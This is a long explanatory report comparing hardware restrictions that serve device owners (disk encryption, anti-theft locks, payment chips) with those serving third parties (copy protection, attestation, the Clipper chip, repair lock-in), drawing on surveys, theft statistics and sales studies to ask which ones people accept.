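# Hardware restrictions that serve the owner or someone else, and which ones people accept

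## What makes a hardware restriction serve its owner or someone else?

A hardware restriction limits what a device will do. The maker builds it into the physical parts, where ordinary software cannot remove it. Phones, laptops, games consoles, printers, cars and payment cards all have them. Some protect the buyer, for instance by keeping a thief out of a stolen phone. Others protect someone else, such as a film studio that does not want customers to copy its films. The subject has become more important because researchers now propose restrictions for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) that would block work that breaks a safety rule.

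The owner here is the person, company or state that has bought and holds a device. A third party is anyone else whose interests a restriction serves: the maker, a rights holder, a government or the public at large. A restriction is owner-serving if it exists mainly to protect the owner against others, and third-party-serving if it exists mainly to protect others' interests, against the owner's wishes if necessary. Both definitions include "mainly" because few restrictions benefit only one side.

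### One laptop, two locked keys

BitLocker encrypts the disk of a Windows laptop, and a chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) protects the key. Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* describes this as protection for data on lost or stolen machines. A thief who moves the drive to another computer can't read the data, because the key stays with the laptop.

The owner of the same laptop then rents a film. The film is also encrypted, and its key is also stored in protected hardware, but this time the hardware keeps the key from the owner. According to Microsoft's *Hardware DRM* (DRM, or digital rights management, is the industry's term for copy protection), the hardware protects both the keys and the decrypted video. If the owner has connected two monitors and only one supports the link encryption that the film's licence requires, the film will not play, even on the monitor that does.

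On many Intel machines, a single component supports both restrictions that serve the owner and restrictions that serve someone else. *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty et al., 2022) describes a small separate computer inside the chipset that runs a built-in TPM, for uses such as disk encryption, and also supports hardware copy protection. Intel generates a random master key for each chipset and programs it into fuses at the factory, and the chipset derives the keys for both functions from that master key. An engineer could not tell from the circuitry alone whom a given restriction serves.

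### The parts that both uses share

Both locks need a secure place to keep a key. Tamper resistance makes a chip's secrets hard to read or alter, even for someone who holds the chip. Older computers kept their keys on the same disk as the files. Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, repeats a comparison of this practice to leaving a safe's combination in the same room as the safe. Schoen describes a remedy called sealed storage, in which the hardware computes the key partly from the identity of the program that requests it and partly from that of the machine. This prevents a virus from getting the key, as well as the right program running on the wrong computer.

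Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* rates the default set-up as adequate against a thief with little skill or limited access, but says that on some machines a person willing to open the case and solder could get past it at reasonable cost. Adding a PIN raises that cost. For films, Microsoft's *Developing SL3000 products* requires protection that specialised tools and professional software cannot break, and that professional hardware tools can break only with difficulty. The stricter standard fits because an owner who wants to break a lock has the device at home, undisturbed, for years.

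Both uses can also rely on a check of the software at start-up. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the usual chain. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes. The TPM stores these numbers and releases the disk key only if they match the expected ones. Otherwise Windows asks for a recovery password. Many copy-protection schemes also require a secured start-up, so that films play only on a machine in a known state. As Schoen notes, a hash doesn't show whether software is good or bad, so the check can't distinguish a change the owner makes on purpose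 from one made by a virus.

The remaining part is remote attestation, a signed report by which a device proves to a distant party what software it is running. It works in steps:

1. The device collects its start-up measurements and signs them with a key that its owner cannot extract.
2. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
3. The party that wanted the report, perhaps a bank, an employer or a website, applies its own policy to the result and decides whether to deal with the device.

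Birkholz and colleagues list uses that serve opposing interests. A health service might protect patients by withholding their records from a computer that fails the check. A manufacturer might require a report before releasing an AI model to a device it has already sold. In that case, Birkholz and colleagues name the customer as a possible attacker.

Encrypting the disk of a single laptop takes only the key storage and the start-up check, and both work without a network. An employer can add attestation to check that nobody has tampered with staff laptops, but the encryption does not depend on it. A film company needs attestation because it has to know what kind of machine will receive the key before sending it. Microsoft's system provides a certificate of the device's security level, and the film company can set a minimum level in the licence.

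### How a distant party gains a say

When Schoen wrote, Microsoft and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, were planning to put all these features into ordinary PCs. Schoen welcomed most of the plan, including sealed storage, but objected to attestation.

In 2003, websites had no reliable way to learn what software a visitor was running. Some online banks required Microsoft's browser, so people who preferred another set theirs to identify itself as Microsoft's. Users of rival browsers did the same when MSN, Microsoft's own web service, briefly blocked them. Attestation prevents this because the chip signs only accurate reports of the software that is running. Owners can decline to send a report but cannot falsify it. A site can then turn away anyone who declines or whose software it does not accept, even for reasons unrelated to security, such as making sure that visitors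 see its advertisements.

Schoen called attestation the "linchpin" of copy protection for the same reason. Without it, a publisher cannot tell whether a customer has swapped the restrictive player for one that copies freely. With a trustworthy report of what the customer is running, the publisher can send the film only to approved players, and sealed storage then keeps it there. On Schoen's account, attestation helps owners when the recipient of the report shares their goals, such as catching a virus early, and harms them when the recipient wants to dictate their choice of software.

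Defenders of the design replied that attestation was voluntary, since owners could withhold a report or turn the TPM off. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, responded by comparing attestation to voting, using a point from the economist Thomas Schelling. The secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because they cannot prove how they voted. If they could, they would be pressured to do so. Similarly, once most people can supply a report, those who run unusual software may lose access to services they already use, even if they never opted in to attestation. Schoen quoted an industry white paper from 2000 that already described the service provider as making the final decision on whether a customer's machine is trustworthy. Schoen proposed an owner override, a control that lets only the owner set aside what the device enforces or reports.

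These were predictions, and Schoen (2004) granted in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* that most of the feared applications were still speculative. Later events partly confirmed the predictions. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request attestations from browsers. In the discussion thread for Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2023), a participant who had modified their own phone objected that the feature could shut out legitimate users. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* listed the browser makers Mozilla and Brave among the critics of the proposal, which Google dropped.

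A narrower version arrived in 2026. Google's reCAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from bots, can now ask a visitor to scan a code with a phone. Android Authority reported in May that an Android phone must run Google's Play Services software to pass. EFF argues that companies will use the check to block people who run independent versions of Android, much like the website in Schoen's example. But Google describes the check as experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles to anyone who cannot complete it, so for now those phone owners are inconvenienced but not excluded outright.

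A maker can also bind an owner without attestation, by fixing a rule in the hardware before the sale. With attestation, even parties who did not build the device, and who may never have dealt with its owner before, can set conditions on how the owner runs it.

### Four questions to ask of any restriction

Schoen's 2004 comments advised anyone assessing a security system to ask whose policy it enforces, and against which attackers. For comparing devices it helps to split that into four questions:

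- Who benefits?
- Who writes the rule?
- Who holds the key, in the sense of being able to read or copy it?
- Who can switch the restriction off and still use the device for its purpose?

Only the question of benefit decides whether a restriction counts as owner-serving or third-party-serving. The other three concern control.

Benefit is also the hardest to settle, because sellers usually say that the owner gains. Gehler and colleagues present hardware copy protection as a help to users who want premium services, and they have a point, since a studio might not offer the film at all without it. A fair test is whether owners would keep the restriction if they could drop it and lose nothing else. Presumably most would keep a lock that stops a thief, but few would keep one that stops them copying a film they could watch anyway. The design history fits that reading, since Microsoft's *Product Overview*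 presents its top protection level as sufficient for the security standards of content producers, including Hollywood.

| Device or feature | Who mainly benefits? | Who writes the rule? | Who holds the key? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption on a personal laptop | Owner | Microsoft sets the default, which the owner can change | The TPM, with a recovery copy in the owner's Microsoft account | Owner |
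| Bank card chip | Cardholder and bank | Bank and card network | Chip and bank; the cardholder cannot read it | Bank |
| Login key for websites | Owner and website | Website | The device; the owner can use the key but not read it | Owner, if the site allows another login |
| Start-up lock (Intel Boot Guard) | Owner, against malicious software | Computer maker | Computer maker | Nobody, after the sale |
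| Company laptop | The company, as owner | The company | The company | The company, but not the employee |
| Film protection | Film companies | Film companies, through the licence | Protected hardware; the owner cannot read it | Film service |
| Anti-cheating check in online games | Honest players and the publisher | Publisher | The player's device; the player cannot read it | Publisher |
| reCAPTCHA phone check | Websites | Google and the website | The phone's secure hardware | Website; the visitor can choose a puzzle instead |

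A hardware restriction can hide a key from its owner or report to a distant party and still work in the owner's favour, so neither feature shows that it serves someone else. A bank card helps protect its holder from fraud by keeping its key secret even from them. If the holder could copy the key out of the chip, so could a dishonest shop. Login keys also serve their owner when they report to a website. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the device itself checks the fingerprint or PIN, so the website needs an attestation that the device is trustworthy.

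Boot Guard can benefit a computer's owner while leaving control with the maker. The maker stores its start-up policy in fuses before shipment, and Gehler and colleagues present this as assurance that the computer runs the maker's authentic software. EFF's *WEI?* (2023) observes that this kind of start-up check can also stop owners who deliberately want to run other software. Owners who never try to do so may not notice the restriction.

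With a company laptop, all four answers favour the owner, but the owner is the company, and the employee who uses the laptop may well find it restrictive. The check in games restricts each player for the benefit of the others, but Schoen thought most players would readily endorse it because each also gains when everyone else complies. EFF opposes attestation on the web but sees a possible place for it in voting machines and for human rights workers who fear that a government has broken into their devices.

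### Three things that "acceptance" can mean

Any comparison of how people received these devices depends on what counts as acceptance. It can mean approval, where people say in a survey that they favour the restriction. It can mean continued use, where people keep buying the device and leave the restriction in place. It can also mean political tolerance of a mandate, where voters, courts and legislators let a government impose the restriction on everyone, including people who would never have chosen it.

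Use is the easiest of these to observe and also the easiest to misread. Windows turns on disk encryption automatically on qualifying machines, and Microsoft gives owners a setting to turn it off. An owner who leaves it on may value it, not care, or not know it exists. The response to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal to have the web report facts about a user's device, suggests that people may also use a technology without approving of it. EFF points out that phone apps already send similar reports to the companies behind them, and people still use those apps, yet by EFF's account an outcry ended the web proposal. The outcry is also weak evidence of general opinion, because the people who follow proposals for web standards are a small and technical group.

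The law can also keep people using restricted devices. According to EFF, people in the United States who distribute tools for a bypass (any act by which an owner defeats, removes or avoids a restriction) risk civil liability and years in prison under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under such a law, some owners who keep a locked device may dislike the lock but see no safe way around it.

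## Why did people accept disk encryption, anti-theft locks and payment chips?

Owners face no such legal threat over disk encryption or a phone's anti-theft lock, because they can turn either off in the settings. They can't turn off the chip in a bank card, but they can still pay in cash. All three restrictions mainly serve the owner, and all three spread very widely with little protest from buyers. People may have accepted them because they benefited from them, or simply because the restrictions were on by default and rarely got in the way.

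### Disk encryption

Windows encrypts a disk with one key, then encrypts that key separately for each permitted way of unlocking the disk. The TPM normally unlocks the disk without the owner noticing. If its start-up check fails, Windows asks for a recovery key, a 48-digit number that it generates when it first encrypts the disk. An iPhone combines the owner's passcode with a secret number inside the processor, so a thief has to guess passcodes on the phone itself. The phone slows the guesses down and can erase its data after ten wrong ones.

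The drawback of disk encryption is that owners who lose their keys can lose their files. A repair shop can't rescue files by taking the disk out of a dead laptop unless the owner has the recovery key. Microsoft can't recover them either if nobody kept a copy of that key.

Disk encryption spread mostly because companies turned it on by default. Apple announced in September 2014 that it would encrypt iPhones by default, and Google announced the same for Android a few days later, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of American disputes over encryption. No law required this, and the loudest objections came from the government. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that the change would let people put themselves beyond the law, and asked Congress to make companies keep a way for investigators with a warrant to read the data. Kehl and colleagues,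 who favour strong encryption, write that many users welcomed the change.

### Anti-theft locks

Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone in September 2013. It works in three steps:

1. The owner signs in with an Apple account and turns on Apple's tracking service. Apple then records that this phone belongs to this account.
2. A thief erases the phone to sell it as new.
3. The erased phone has to contact Apple's servers before it will work, and they refuse to activate it until someone enters the password of the original account.

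Erasing the phone doesn't help the thief because the record of ownership is on Apple's servers. Officials and journalists called this and similar features "kill switches", since the owner can use them to disable a stolen phone remotely.

A thief who had watched the owner type the passcode could use it to change the account password and then turn the lock off. Apple later added Stolen Device Protection, which requires the owner's face or fingerprint for such changes and does not accept the passcode instead. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, changing the account password also requires an hour's wait. Owners at first had to turn the feature on themselves, but Apple made it the default in 2026 with iOS 26.4, as TechRadar reported in *This is going to make a massive difference*.

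These locks restrict honest people too. An owner who needs to change a password while travelling has to wait the same hour as a thief. An owner who forgets the account password needs proof of purchase to get help from Apple. Someone who sells a phone without signing out first leaves the buyer with a phone that won't activate without the seller's account password. Refurbishers, who buy used phones in bulk, have complained for years that they can only break locked phones up for parts, even when the previous owners gave them up willingly.

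Choice, default settings and law all helped anti-theft locks spread. Activation Lock began as part of an optional service, and Apple made it a default in autumn 2014 with the iPhone 6, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015). Minnesota and California passed laws requiring manufacturers to provide anti-theft features by July 1, 2015. California's law had wide support from prosecutors and police, according to Reuters' *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015). The wireless industry lobbied against the bill, and EFF warned that people other than the owner might gain control of the switch, but no public revolt followed. The California law placed the duty on manufacturers and allowed owners to turn the feature off.

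### Did the locks reduce theft?

In February 2015 officials in three cities announced that phone theft had fallen sharply since Apple introduced the lock. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) reports that iPhone robberies fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York. In London the number of phones stolen each month had halved since September 2013, which meant about 20,000 fewer victims a year. William Bratton, New York's police commissioner, said the timing was "no coincidence".

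Comparing crime before and after a change cannot show that the change caused the difference, because other things, such as better policing or an existing decline in street crime, could have contributed. The officials who announced the figures had also campaigned for laws requiring the locks, so they had a reason to credit the locks.

The announced percentages don't show whether thieves also took fewer phones of other makes. AFP reports that robberies of all mobile phones fell by 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York, but these totals include iPhones. If iPhones accounted for about two-thirds of phone robberies beforehand, the fall in iPhone robberies explains the whole decline in both cities, and robberies of other phones did not change. If the iPhone share was smaller, robberies of other phones also fell, which suggests a broader cause. If it was larger, robberies of other phones rose,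 which suggests that thieves switched targets. Still, iPhone robberies fell more than phone robberies overall, as one would expect if the lock worked.

National figures are no more reliable. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves stole 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, but warned that a change of method could explain part of the fall. The National Consumers League estimated that 1.6 million Americans had handheld devices stolen in 2012, about half the Consumer Reports figure for 2013.

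The improvement did not last, at least in London. The Metropolitan Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies there in 2024, according to its *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The 2015 announcement implied roughly 20,000 victims a year. The two counts may cover different offences, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the lock had not solved the problem. Thieves made money from locked phones by resetting them with illicit software or selling them for parts. One smuggling network sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in 2024 and 2025, about 40% of all phones stolen in London at the time, according to the force's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*.

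In March 2026 Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, told technology companies to stop the resale of stolen phones or face a call for legislation, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*. By June Apple had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default and begun telling the police whether stolen phones came back into use. Apple also blocked the software used to reset stolen phones, and early data indicated that thieves had failed to reset the vast majority of those stolen in the preceding weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft*.

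Thefts are falling again. London had 39,793 offences from January to August 2026, about a fifth fewer than in the same months of 2025. But the decline began in 2025, before Apple's changes, and coincided with a police campaign of raids, drones and hundreds of arrests. Like the 2015 figures, the new ones therefore don't show how much the locks contributed. The evidence that thieves can no longer reset most phones is more direct, because it concerns how the lock works.

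Stronger locks that only the owner can open have also led thieves to target the owner. The Metropolitan Police report that criminals now contact victims while posing as trusted organisations to get their passwords, and sometimes threaten them.

### Payment chips

The chip in a bank card is a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and signs payments or logins without revealing the keys. Older cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe that was the same for every purchase, so a dishonest waiter with a cheap reader could make a working copy. A chip payment is different each time:

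1. The shop's terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip combines these with a running count of its payments and uses its secret key to compute a short code.
3. The bank, which can derive the same key, repeats the calculation and approves the payment if the codes match.

A thief who records the exchange gets a code that is useless for any other payment. The thief would need the key to copy the card, and the chip has no command that reveals it, even to the cardholder. The cardholder therefore can't make a spare card or move the card to another device without the bank's help, but few people ever want to. Phones that make contactless payments similarly hold payment keys that the owner can use but not copy.

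Banks and card networks brought in payment chips through rules about who pays for fraud. Consumers did not drive the change, and for the most part neither did the law. From October 2015 the main American card networks made shops liable for many counterfeit-card losses if the customer had a chip card and the shop had no chip terminal. This put pressure on shops and banks, while cardholders simply received a new card in the post.

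Fraud losses still caused a dispute, which for cardholders was about evidence. From 2006, British banks made customers enter a PIN when paying with the chip. If a customer denied making a payment, the bank could cite its record that someone had used the real card and the right PIN, and conclude that the customer had been careless or was lying. In 2010 Steven Murdoch and colleagues at the University of Cambridge showed that this conclusion could be wrong. They placed a small device between a stolen card and the terminal, which made the terminal accept any PIN. British rules in force since 2009 say that a bank's record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. American federal law generally limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50.

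Those rules affect whether the chip serves its holder. A key that nobody can copy protects the holder from thieves, but it also supports the bank's claim that only the holder could have paid. If the bank bears most of the loss from fraud, the holder gets the protection with little risk of being charged for a thief's payments. Consumer law, as well as the hardware, therefore probably helps explain why cardholders accept the chip.

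### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would give owners strong encryption and let the government decrypt their calls. As Kehl and colleagues explain, the chip would sit inside a telephone and scramble conversations with a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying. The cipher was stronger than the established alternatives. Under an arrangement engineers call key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies so that neither could listen in alone. With every call the chip would also transmit the Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data that officials could use to obtain the right key. Given lawful authorisation, the two agencies would release their halves and investigators could decrypt the call.

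Officials offered owners a real benefit along with a weakness that served someone else. They kept the chip voluntary but planned to buy enough devices to make it the market standard.

The response was overwhelmingly hostile. Only two of the 320 comments that the government's standards agency received were positive. A trade group of 26 large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, attacked the plan on economic grounds. An online petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures, a huge number at the time. These were the views of people who cared enough to write or sign, but a poll of the general public pointed the same way. Elmer-DeWitt (1994), in *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, reported a Time/CNN survey of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls more important than the ability of police to tap them. After hearing a description of the Clipper chip,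 80% opposed it. The article does not print that description, and many people were probably forming an opinion on the spot, so the 80% is weaker evidence than settled views would be.

The plan may have ended for reasons other than public opinion. Kehl and colleagues say it finally failed because Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's laboratories, found a bypass in 1994. A user could try many values until the chip accepted a false access field, which kept the strong encryption but shut the government out. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues instead that the government gave up on key escrow because industry warned that it would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. If that is right, buyers still mattered, because the companies were warning that foreign customers would refuse equipment that American spies could tap. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, now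 cites Clipper as a warning against building kill switches into its own products.

The Clipper chip and default phone encryption both offered to keep out thieves and eavesdroppers, but they differed in who else could get in. Comparing them therefore supports the view that people care about whom a restriction serves, although the two also differed in other ways, including how they were introduced. The government announced Clipper as a policy and asked for comments, which gave opponents something to organise against, while phone encryption arrived in a software update.

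### Recovery keys and the police

Many Windows laptops now resemble Clipper in one respect. They send the disk's recovery key to Microsoft's servers by default, as HSToday's *Microsoft Gave FBI Set of Bitlocker Encryption Keys to Unlock Suspects' Laptops* notes, and Microsoft hands keys over when it receives a valid legal order.

Forbes' *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data, Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026) brought this to wider attention in January. Federal investigators in Guam, who suspected fraud by people running the island's Covid unemployment programme, obtained a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops, and Microsoft supplied them. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* calls it the first known case. Investigators may be unable to unlock a device without such a key. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With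 FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a forensic expert at another federal agency, who told a court in 2025 that the agency had no tools to break into devices encrypted with BitLocker.

Microsoft receives about 20 requests a year for BitLocker recovery keys. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys*, treats this as the number of times the company gives the FBI access, but Microsoft told Forbes that in many cases it cannot help because the owner never stored a key with it. Unlike with Clipper, owners can keep the recovery key themselves, and the copy at Microsoft is mainly for people who forget their passwords. Most owners are far more likely to forget a password than to have the FBI seize their laptop. Still, an owner who never looked at the setting has given Microsoft, and through it the courts, a way into the disk. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union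 warned that foreign governments with poor human rights records may make the same demand.

It is unclear why this arrangement met so much less opposition than Clipper. Owners may prefer that a company, rather than the government, keep their keys, or they may value the rescue service. They may also not have known about it, since the default drew little public attention before the Guam case. The muted reaction before 2026 is therefore weak evidence that people approved.

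### The 2016 dispute over a suspect's phone

Public support for encryption looks weaker when a suspected terrorist has used the phone. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had an iPhone that one of the attackers had used, but not its passcode. A federal court ordered Apple to help investigators bypass the function that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses. Apple refused, arguing that a tool to do this would endanger other customers. The attacker's employer, San Bernardino County, legally owned the phone and had agreed to the search, so in this unusual case the encryption was keeping out the owner as well as the police.

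Most polls found more support for the FBI than for Apple. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple in Dispute Over Unlocking* (2016) found that 51% of 1,002 Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. The survey included only 333 iPhone owners, who favoured unlocking by 47% to 43%, a gap that could be due to chance. Owners of other smartphones favoured it by 53% to 38%. If people defended only the restrictions that protected them personally, iPhone owners should have clearly favoured Apple.

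The wording may have affected the result. Interviewers asked whether Apple should unlock the phone, but WGBH's *Poll* (2016) pointed out that the court had ordered Apple to help disable the erase function. Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016) shows that interviewers gave both the FBI's argument and Apple's, in random order, before asking the question. A quarter of respondents had heard nothing about the dispute.

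A Morning Consult poll of 1,935 registered voters suggests how people could favour unlocking this phone and still value encryption. The Verge's *Most Americans still think Apple should comply with FBI orders* reports that just over half wanted Apple to comply and 33% did not, but 54% thought that requiring all technology companies to provide such access would make their own data less secure. Because both groups were majorities, at least some people wanted Apple to open the phone even though they expected a general rule of this kind to make their own data less secure.

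In a Newsweek poll taken just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 54% favoured reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, even if it infringed on people's privacy, and 39% did not. *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question* (McCullagh, 2001) gives the full question. The 2001 and 2016 results differ from those of 1994, but the three polls asked about different things, so they do not show a trend. They do suggest that many people judge a lock partly by whom they imagine it protects. A restriction that serves the owner can lose majority support when the owner is a suspected terrorist.

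The FBI eventually got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its case, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply.

### Approval or an unnoticed default?

The best evidence of outright approval is for anti-theft locks. In a poll of 1,109 British adults in May 2026, 83% backed the permanent blocking of stolen smartphones. The Metropolitan Police, who published the result, were campaigning for this measure, and support might have been lower if the question had mentioned second-hand buyers who end up with a locked phone. Still, a majority would remain even if the poll overstated support by 30 percentage points.

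People who approve of a protection in a poll won't necessarily make the effort to use it. In a 2015 Consumer Reports survey, only 46% of respondents locked their phone's screen with a four-digit PIN or something stronger, and only 33% backed up their data. Those without a screen lock probably didn't want thieves to read their messages, but hadn't got round to setting a PIN or found it a nuisance to enter one many times a day. The officials who announced the theft figures that year asked every manufacturer to follow Apple and switch anti-theft locks on by default, because optional locks would leave many phones unprotected. Apple's change to Stolen Device Protection in 2026 followed the same logic.

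Defaults therefore probably explain much of why so many people use these restrictions. Disk encryption is the clearest case, since an owner can use it for years without noticing it. Cardholders never had to decide whether to use payment chips. A better test of approval than counting users would be to sell the same phone to some buyers with the lock on and to others with it off, tell both groups about the setting, and see how many change it.

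But a default restriction lasts only if owners leave it on. Copy protection was also on by default, and many owners went to considerable trouble to remove it. Owners of encrypted laptops and locked phones could more easily turn the restrictions off in the settings, yet no movement formed to urge them to do so. The default probably got these restrictions onto the devices, and they probably stayed because they seldom stopped owners from doing what they wanted.

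## Why did people resist copy protection and vendor lock-in, and how far?

Copy protection stopped owners from doing what they wanted. Someone who bought a CD in the 1990s could play it on any player, lend it to a friend and copy it onto a tape for the car. Record companies later sold songs as locked files that allowed much less. Vendor lock-in, a design that ties owners to the maker's supplies or repairs, disrupted other habits, such as buying cheap ink or using a local repair shop. Both mainly serve record companies, film studios and manufacturers rather than owners. Large majorities tell pollsters they object to limits on repair, yet some of the most restricted products sell in enormous numbers.

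### How the locks work

Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, tied each song to the buyer's account:

1. The store encrypted the song and sent the buyer the scrambled file.
2. The buyer signed in on a computer. Apple added that computer to a short list of approved machines and sent it the key.
3. The iTunes program used the key to play the song, and passed the key on to any iPod the buyer connected.
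4. A computer that was not on the list had no key, so a copy of the file would not play there.

The list of authorized computers held three at first and later five. Zhang (2014) writes in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* that a buyer could move a song to any iPod in the household but had more trouble moving it between computers. The songs also would not play on most rival players, so a customer with hundreds of songs had a reason to keep buying iPods.

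Buyers of locked files also depended on the store to keep supplying keys. In 2008 Microsoft told customers of its closed MSN Music store that it would soon stop issuing keys for new computers, but postponed the date after they complained. Streaming services lock songs and films in much the same way, but the key expires when the subscription does.

Many printer cartridges carry a chip that works like the one in a bank card. The printer sends it a random number and works only if the chip's secret key produces the right answer. The chip also records how much ink is left, so the printer may treat a refilled cartridge as empty. Printer makers use the secret key, which in a bank card keeps out thieves, to keep out competitors. They often sell the printer cheaply and make their profit on ink, so they lose money when customers buy ink elsewhere.

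Rival ink companies copy the chips in printer cartridges, and printer makers respond with software updates that change how the printer checks them. In September 2016, many HP printers rejected cartridges that had worked until then. HP apologised for how it had communicated the change and offered software without the check, but it still uses the method on many printers.

Parts pairing is software that makes a replacement part work fully only after the manufacturer has approved it. On a phone it typically works like this:

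1. The factory records the serial numbers of parts such as the screen, battery and fingerprint reader in the phone's memory.
2. The phone reads the numbers from chips in the parts and compares them with its record.
3. If a number doesn't match, the phone shows a warning or turns off a feature.
4. A repairer with access to the manufacturer's system connects the phone to it, and the system approves the new part.

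When a shop moves a genuine screen between two identical phones, the phone that receives it can still show a warning or lose a feature.

Tractors contain many small computers, and a mechanic who replaces one may need the maker's software to get the tractor running again. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, John Deere often supplied the necessary tools only to its authorised dealers. A farmer who had the right part and could fit it might still have to wait for a dealer in the middle of the harvest.

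### What buyers told researchers

*Consumer Perceptions of the Right to Repair* (Perzanowski, 2021) is the most detailed survey of opinion on repair. In March 2020 Perzanowski, a law professor, questioned 838 Americans online. All of them had bought a smartphone, tablet, smart speaker, digital camera or smart refrigerator in the past year or were thinking of buying one. The group roughly matched the population in age, sex and income but was better educated.

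The vast majority of respondents agreed that buying the device gave them the right to repair it themselves or take it to a shop of their choice, and 60% agreed strongly. Among people asked about digital cameras, 75% agreed strongly. Perzanowski suggests that agreement may be stronger for cameras because they predate many of the recent repair restrictions. If so, people object most to restrictions when they remember having more freedom.

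Perzanowski also asked people to describe in their own words how they would feel if the maker limited repair, and 67% of the answers were negative and 9% were positive. "Angry" was the most common word, and 17 people felt "cheated". Those who approved mostly trusted the maker to do a better repair or wanted to keep their warranty.

Of the respondents, 72% said they would be less likely to buy a device if they knew about such a limit, and 70% said they would pay less for it. These answers probably overstate the effect on actual purchases, because the question offered no lower price or other advantage in exchange for the limit. Perzanowski discusses a counterexample in the same article, Apple's AirPods. These wireless earphones are full of glue, and the repair company iFixit gave them a repairability score of zero, yet Apple sold 35 million pairs in 2018 and nearly 60 million in 2019. Either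 the buyers didn't know about the problem or it didn't bother them enough to stop them.

Three surveys found strong support for repair laws. In Perzanowski's survey, 86% favoured making manufacturers provide parts, tools and information on reasonable terms. Consumer Reports, which campaigns for such laws, surveyed 2,075 American adults in late 2021 and found that 84% agreed with a similar policy. In its 2024 survey, reported in *Right to Repair*, 82% thought manufacturers should have to supply independent repairers. The questions differed, but the similar results suggest that support is broad and steady.

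Few people follow the issue closely, though. In Perzanowski's survey, 52% were not at all familiar with the idea of a right to repair. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2025) found that 76% of adults were unsure whether their state had a repair law, about the same as a year earlier. Even in the five states that then had laws covering digital devices, 71% were unsure, according to Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?* (2025). If they had resented the restrictions every day, they would probably have noticed that a law had loosened them.

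Many people have had trouble getting products repaired, but they don't necessarily blame a lock. In the 2021 Consumer Reports survey, 53% said they had replaced a broken product sooner than they wanted because they couldn't find a repairer they were happy with. When Perzanowski asked about experiences with phone and tablet repairs, 52% said that repairs were too expensive and 24% that parts and tools were unavailable. Lock-in can raise the price of a repair by keeping competitors out, but customers can't tell that from the bill.

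### What happened when record companies removed the lock

Music sales can show whether copy protection affects what people buy, because the four largest record companies dropped it at different times. EMI did so in 2007, and the other three finished in 2009. Zhang compared monthly sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists before and after EMI's change. Anything that raised digital music sales overall, such as the spread of iPods, should have helped all four companies. After checking that EMI's sales had not already been growing faster than the others', Zhang treated their extra growth after the change as the effect of removing copy protection.

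Digital sales rose by 10%. Top-selling albums did not gain, and almost all the benefit went to less popular albums. Zhang's 2014 draft reports a 30% increase in sales for those albums, and the published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports 40%.

Zhang's explanation is that unlocked songs were easier to share, so more people discovered music they had not heard on the radio, and some of them then bought it. To test this, Zhang looked at artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with both EMI and another company. After EMI removed its locks, these artists' less popular albums from the other companies also sold better, although the locks on those albums had not changed.

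If many people had been refusing to buy locked music, sales of hits should also have risen when the locks were removed. They didn't, so people who already knew they wanted an album apparently bought it with or without the lock. Copy protection reduced the record companies' sales mostly by making music harder for potential buyers to discover. Zhang's results are therefore good evidence that the locks were bad for business, but weak evidence that customers boycotted them.

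### Votes, laws and lawsuits

Massachusetts voters have twice backed a right to repair cars. In 2012, 86% voted to give owners and independent garages the diagnostic information that dealers get. Little was at stake in that vote, because state lawmakers had already passed a compromise.

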